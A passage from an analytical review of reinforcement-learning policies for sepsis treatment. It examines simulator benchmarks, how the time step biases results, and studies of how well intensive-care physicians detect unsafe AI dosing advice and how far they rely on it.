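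The BCQ example suggests that experts would have to agree on the harm in nearly every case. Suppose each of the 133 patients receives either doses that experts agree are harmful or other unsupported doses, but not both, and the mean rule gives both groups the same survival. Because its lead is so small, the masked version would be certified to beat the unmasked one only if at least 127 of the 133 were in the first group.

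Expert agreement could also raise the lower end of the interval. The terminate rule treats a slightly unusual dose of fluid as fatal, which no intensive-care doctor would believe. If experts agree that a dose is acceptable, the team could replace the assumed death with the lowest survival rate the panel considers plausible. That would probably narrow the clinicians' interval a lot, because nearly half of their simulated patients receive an unsupported dose.

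The panel would need to answer a slightly different question from the usual one. In a RAND/UCLA rating, experts compare a treatment's benefits with its harms, whereas the assumption is about how a dose compares with the doses doctors usually give in that state. A dose could do more harm than good and still be better than the usual doses.

### Simulated patients in continuous time

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, instead fitted a separate model to each of 770 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Each model combines simple physiological equations with a neural network that corrects them, and predicts the patient's condition after any dose and any length of time.

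Each patient's model is fitted only to data on the treatment that patient received, yet its equations predict the response to every dose in the permitted range. Unlike ICU-Sepsis, it has no list of supported pairs to show which predictions rest on data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a good match with the recorded course of an illness doesn't validate the predicted response to other treatments, and that more records of the same kind can't fix this.

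The safety cost counts how many of three limits a patient breaks at a decision point:

- blood lactate of 4.0 mmol per litre or more
- oxygen saturation of 88% or less
- a vasopressor dose at or above a set maximum

The main safety result is the share of time that lactate stays below 4.0. Other benchmarks use limits of 2.0 and 8.5, so the same simulated patient could be rated safe or unsafe depending on the benchmark.

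A more serious concern is that the equations build in one answer to the disputed question. In the lactate equation, vasopressors raise lactate and fluid lowers it. The neural network can correct this where a patient's data contradict it, but the equation has more influence for untried doses. The sepsis model also leaves out blood pressure, so it can't directly show the main benefit of a vasopressor. The reward penalises vasopressors twice, through the organ-failure score and through a separate deduction. If a policy in MedGym learns to prefer fluid, that preference may come more from these design choices than from how patients respond to treatment.

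Wang and colleagues trained policies with and without a limit on the safety cost and tested them on 70 patients. The table shows the share of time with lactate below 4.0 for one learning method (TRPO), with decisions at fixed intervals.

| What the policy trained on | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own model | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| A model of similar patients | 92.2% | 91.5% |
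| A model of all training patients | 91.2% | 89.2% |

The limit helped only when the policy had trained on the same patient it would treat, which is impossible for a new admission. The other differences are small compared with the variation between patients, and each policy had only one training run. Still, they provide no evidence that a limit learned on some patients protects others.

### How the time step changes the result

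MedGym also lets a policy choose when to make its next decision, up to 36 hours ahead. With the safety limit in place, this option slightly lowered the average organ-failure score at all three levels of training, but lactate spent less time in the safe range at two of them. This may be because training counts the safety cost only at decision points, so when a policy waits longer between decisions, lactate can rise and fall again without counting against the limit.

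The four-hour time steps in ICU-Sepsis create a related problem, which also affects the supported pairs. Frost and colleagues had shown that time windows often reverse the apparent order of a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it. They then measured the consequences in a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the FDA accepts in place of animal tests, modified so that decisions came at irregular times. They trained three offline methods on the same simulated records, either unprocessed or converted to regular steps, and ran the resulting policies on 30 virtual patients.

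Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the policy that produced the records, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on unprocessed data. Only policies trained on unprocessed data consistently gave patients more time in the healthy glucose range and fewer episodes that ended early because glucose became dangerously high or low.

The usual check, which estimates the policies' performance from the same windowed records, would have missed the failure. Frost and colleagues found that these estimates were 1.5 to 3 times the policies' actual performance, while estimates from the unprocessed records were fairly accurate. An interval for ICU-Sepsis would not reveal this kind of error, because both of its endpoints come from windowed records.

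The size of the effect may not carry over to sepsis. Decisions in the simulator came at random times, whereas doctors tend to act when a patient gets worse, and the virtual patients had fewer measurements than real ones. But converting data to regular steps is common. Of the 50 medical studies of offline reinforcement learning that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used data converted this way, and 45 relied entirely on evaluation from past records.

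Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same MIMIC-III sepsis patients. The best and most stable results came from one-hour and two-hour steps combined with a fixed model of the clinicians' behaviour. The pattern changed with a different learning set-up, so shorter steps were not always better.

Sun and Tang's evidence is weaker than evidence from a simulated trial because they had to estimate each policy's value by importance sampling. An 80-hour record has 20 four-hour steps but 80 one-hour steps, so with one-hour steps each weight is a product of four times as many factors, and a few patients can dominate the result. They capped the largest weights to limit this, which introduced some bias. They also tested policies on data with a different step length. A one-hour policy tested on four-hour data receives only one observation per window, so they assumed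 it would repeat its first dose for the remaining three hours.

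## Testing unsafe advice on clinicians

A simulator can run a policy without a doctor, but in a hospital, a clinician would decide whether to follow advice from a program like the AI Clinician. Safety rules in the program would remove some dangerous recommendations, and the clinician would have to catch the rest.

Suppose a policy would recommend 20 dangerous doses in 1,000 decisions and its rules block 15 of them. If clinicians stop four of the other five, one reaches a patient. But the two safeguards may fail on the same cases. Rules catch extreme doses, which clinicians also recognise most easily, so the five that get past the rules are probably the hardest to spot. Clinicians may also check less carefully if they know the policy has safety rules. A team therefore has to test the policy together with the people who will use it, rather than measure each safeguard separately and multiply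 the results.

### A simulated ward round

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how well clinicians catch dangerous advice. In the study, 38 intensive-care physicians went one at a time into a simulated ward at Imperial College London. Each saw six patients with sepsis, all represented by the same mannequin, and had a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. An experimenter played the nurse and gave scripted answers.

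For each patient, the physician went through three steps:

1. Examine the patient, prescribe fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, and say whether they would like a second opinion.
2. See the program's recommendation, then answer the same questions again.
3. Say whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to give it automatically.

The last question separates disagreement from alarm, since a physician may dislike a dose without thinking it dangerous.

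The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, without using a real program, and gave each physician four safe and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme under- or overdoses, defined much as in the 2022 safety analysis of the AI Clinician. One was a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), reports 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels in a pilot. The pilot doctors came from Imperial's own critical-care research group, so doctors at another hospital might have agreed less.

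A block would remove these doses before anyone saw them. The experiment therefore shows how well physicians do without safety rules in the program, and probably overstates how well they would catch what the rules miss.

### How often physicians stopped the advice

| Physicians' response | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |
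| Either of these | 92% | not reported |
| Average change in their own fluid dose | 40 ml/hour | 80 ml/hour |
| Average change in their own vasopressor dose | 0.08 µg/kg/min | 0.01 µg/kg/min |

The paper's summary compares 92% for unsafe advice with 29% for safe advice, but only the first figure includes requests for a second opinion. Including them in both would raise the safe-advice figure to at least 36%. Physicians also wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before they saw any advice, so some of these requests were unrelated to spotting a danger. The 83% figure (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) is a better measure of detection.

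A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe. If only 20 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe, physicians responding as they did in the experiment would reject about 17 of them, along with 284 safe ones. Many of those 284 rejections might be reasonable, because "safe" meant only that a dose wasn't dangerous, and the physicians' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely.

Physicians can also be influenced by a recommendation they reject. They changed their own prescription in 46% of trials, and the average change in vasopressor was eight times as large after unsafe advice as after safe advice. Suppose a physician plans a dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50, rejects it and prescribes 0.18. In the experiment, this counts as a danger caught, even though the dose is nearly double what the physician planned. Festor and colleagues found that the physicians most swayed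 by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which offers some protection. Counting the final prescriptions that broke a safety rule would measure how much danger remained.

No measured factor reliably predicted which physicians would catch unsafe advice. Junior physicians stopped 79% of it and senior physicians 83%, a difference that chance could explain. Experience of AI research made no clear difference, and neither did how far a physician's first dose was from the group's average. But physicians let only about 13 unsafe recommendations through, so only the strongest predictors could have been detected. Juniors asked for a second opinion much more often than seniors (70% against 28%), and if those requests count as catching unsafe advice, juniors caught slightly more of it.

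After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to persuade the physician not to stop the dose. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and let it go ahead.

### What physicians looked at

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The program's screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe.

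The screen also showed four explanations: how much better the program rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important patient features, and the three most influential training cases. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. The sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

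Festor and colleagues also found that physicians didn't look back at the chart, monitor or mannequin significantly more after unsafe advice. The physicians seem to have recognised a dangerous dose by comparing it with the one they had just chosen, without trying to work out where the program had gone wrong. If so, asking clinicians for their own plan first may protect patients more than explaining the program's advice does.

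The study doesn't rule out that a better explanation would help. Each patient's safe and unsafe doses came with the same four explanations, so a physician could not have learned from the explanations whether the dose on the screen was safe.

An explanation can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians' belief that a citation supported a model's answer predicted whether they deferred to that answer. The researchers didn't vary the citations experimentally, so physicians who already trusted an answer may have been more likely to believe its citation supported it.

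### Following part of a recommendation

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) used real recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician that they had retrained on newer records. Their 24 participants were 15 attending physicians (the most senior grade), three physicians in specialist training and six advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions in intensive care. Each participant thought aloud over a video call while deciding whether to raise, lower or maintain fluid and vasopressor doses for four real patients. They saw the program's advice for every patient except the first.

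The researchers picked moments when the program's recommendation differed from what doctors usually did. Nobody knew the right answer, so they compared each decision with three references.

| Patient | AI Clinician | Clinician who treated the patient | Most attending physicians in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 76, low blood pressure | Same fluid, more vasopressor | More fluid, same vasopressor | More fluid, same vasopressor |
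| Woman of 39, diabetes and poor kidney function | More of both | More fluid, same vasopressor | More fluid, same vasopressor |
| Man of 74, heart failure, on a high vasopressor dose | More fluid, less vasopressor | More fluid, less vasopressor | More fluid, less vasopressor |
| Woman of 63, low blood pressure | More fluid, same vasopressor | Same fluid, more vasopressor | More fluid, same vasopressor |

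A participant who gives the last patient more fluid agrees with the program and the attending physicians but not with the clinician who treated her. Large trials have not settled the choice between fluid and vasopressor, so none of the columns can be treated as the correct answers.

Participants' decisions fully matched the program's about 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% when they didn't. Their agreement with the attending majority was 50% with advice and 63% without. This drop is hard to interpret because the majority came from decisions made without advice, which were bound to match it fairly well. Each of the 15 attending physicians treated only one patient without the program, so each majority was based on about four votes.

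The recordings were more informative than these rates. Seven participants ignored the program, three either followed it completely or overruled it, and two accepted at least part of its advice every time. The other 12 did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating: they took the advice on one drug but not the other, changed the dose, or postponed part of the treatment. One planned to start with fluid and add the recommended vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient didn't respond.

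Negotiating, where a clinician follows only part of a recommendation, creates a risk that the program's rules can't remove, because they check the recommended fluid and vasopressor doses as a pair. Suppose a patient has a MAP of 50, the clinician plans to give fluid, and the program recommends a vasopressor without fluid. The recommendation satisfies scenario A, the rule against leaving low blood pressure untreated. But if the clinician follows the advice to drop the fluid and delays the vasopressor, the patient gets neither for now. One participant did postpone fluid after seeing a vasopressor recommendation. A hospital could guard against this by applying the same rules to the clinician's final order.

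### Scoring decisions without an answer key

Researchers usually say that a person over-relies on a program when they accept advice that is wrong. Judging advice wrong requires a reference answer, and *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) used experts' choices of antidepressant. Clinicians' accuracy was 0.357 with no advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with incorrect advice. Incorrect advice lowered accuracy by more than correct advice raised it, and only the drop was statistically significant. But if other experts would have chosen different drugs, some of the choices scored as errors would count as correct.

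Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much the choice of answer key can affect results. They asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect program. The students' accuracy, scored against the labels in a public database, rose from 60.4% without the program to 65.3% with it. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

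When a student accepts the program's verdict of "healthy" on an indeterminate image, the decision counts as appropriate trust if the answer key marks the knee as healthy and as over-reliance if it doesn't. Baltay and colleagues found that the direction of the remaining over-reliance depended on how they handled these images. The students were not clinicians, and the panel members often disagreed, but the same problem would arise with doctors choosing doses.

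When experts agree only in part, researchers can score only some of the clinicians' decisions. If experts agree that the final prescription is harmful, researchers can count it as an error, whether the idea came from the program or the clinician. If experts dispute both the recommended dose and the clinician's choice, researchers can't score the departure from the advice as right or wrong. They can still report how far the advice moved the dose and whether it made clinicians' choices more alike, but they can't call either change an improvement. The same applies to set-valued advice, where a clinician may have good reason to choose a dose that isn't on the list.

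Counting acceptances and rejections also misses some useful responses. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) points out that even incorrect advice may prompt a clinician to order a test or see the patient again sooner. In the AI Clinician study, 11 of the 24 participants said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to having their legs raised. Gathering it may be the best response in a disputed case, but the study offered only changes of dose.

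### When physicians have only the program to go on

Researchers can judge advice by patient outcomes instead of expert opinion, at least when they invent the patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) recruited people online who said they were doctors and analysed the results of 223 of them. Each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI system labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, and participants could have discovered this because they learned after every decision whether the patient had recovered.

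| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| Share treated, "high" v "low" sensitivity | 89% v 56% | 78% v 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug, "high" v "low" | 69.5 v 51 | 67.6 v 47.2 |
| Correct rating, from 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians treated "highly sensitive" patients more often and thought the drug worked better for them. In the second experiment, they also thought an ineffective drug had a considerable effect.

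By following the labels, physicians missed some of the evidence against those labels. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw what happened without the drug in only about three. But a lack of untreated patients can't fully explain the ratings. In the second experiment, physicians treated about 11 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and left about 19 untreated. Treated and untreated patients recovered equally often, yet the average rating was still 47.

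The results don't show that physicians trust AI in particular. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, using labels not presented as coming from AI, and in the first experiment physicians' attitudes to AI did not clearly affect whom they treated. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to a classification system can be sensible when a doctor knows nothing else about a disease.

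That may be why these physicians did much worse than the ones at Imperial, who knew sepsis well and had chosen a dose before seeing the advice. When the dose is disputed, clinicians would probably perform somewhere between these two groups, because they know the disease but have no firm answer of their own, and so have less reason to resist the advice. One participant in the AI Clinician study accepted a vasopressor in place of the fluid they would have given, calling the choice "a coin toss anyway".

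### From the simulation to the ward

Several features of the Imperial experiment probably made physicians more alert than they would be at work. The physicians knew researchers were watching them, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the program prospectively. After every recommendation, the researchers also asked whether they would stop it. A doctor on a busy night shift gets no such prompt, and may look less closely after accepting 50 sound recommendations in a row.

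A real ward also has protections that the simulation lacked. Intensive-care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it. Doctors can also watch how a patient responds and change the treatment, whereas participants in the experiment made a single decision about each patient.

None of these studies measured outcomes for real patients. The Imperial study counted a physician's decision to stop a dose as correct if the researchers and their pilot panel considered the dose unsafe.

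In a trial with patients, clinicians would follow the advice only in part. In the AI Clinician study, full agreement with the program rose from 33% to 42%, so the advice produced only about an eighth of the change that full compliance would have. If benefit rises in proportion, a policy that could lower mortality by two percentage points would lower it by a quarter of a point, and a trial would need roughly 60 times as many patients to detect the effect as it would with full compliance. The real loss of benefit could be very different, since the figures come from four unusual cases and chance could explain the rise. A trial that found no benefit could mean either that the policy doesn't help or that clinicians rarely followed it. To tell these apart, researchers would need to record the clinician's first plan, the recommendation and the final dose given. Asking for the first plan might itself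 make clinicians more careful, so a hospital that later dropped the question could not assume the same results.
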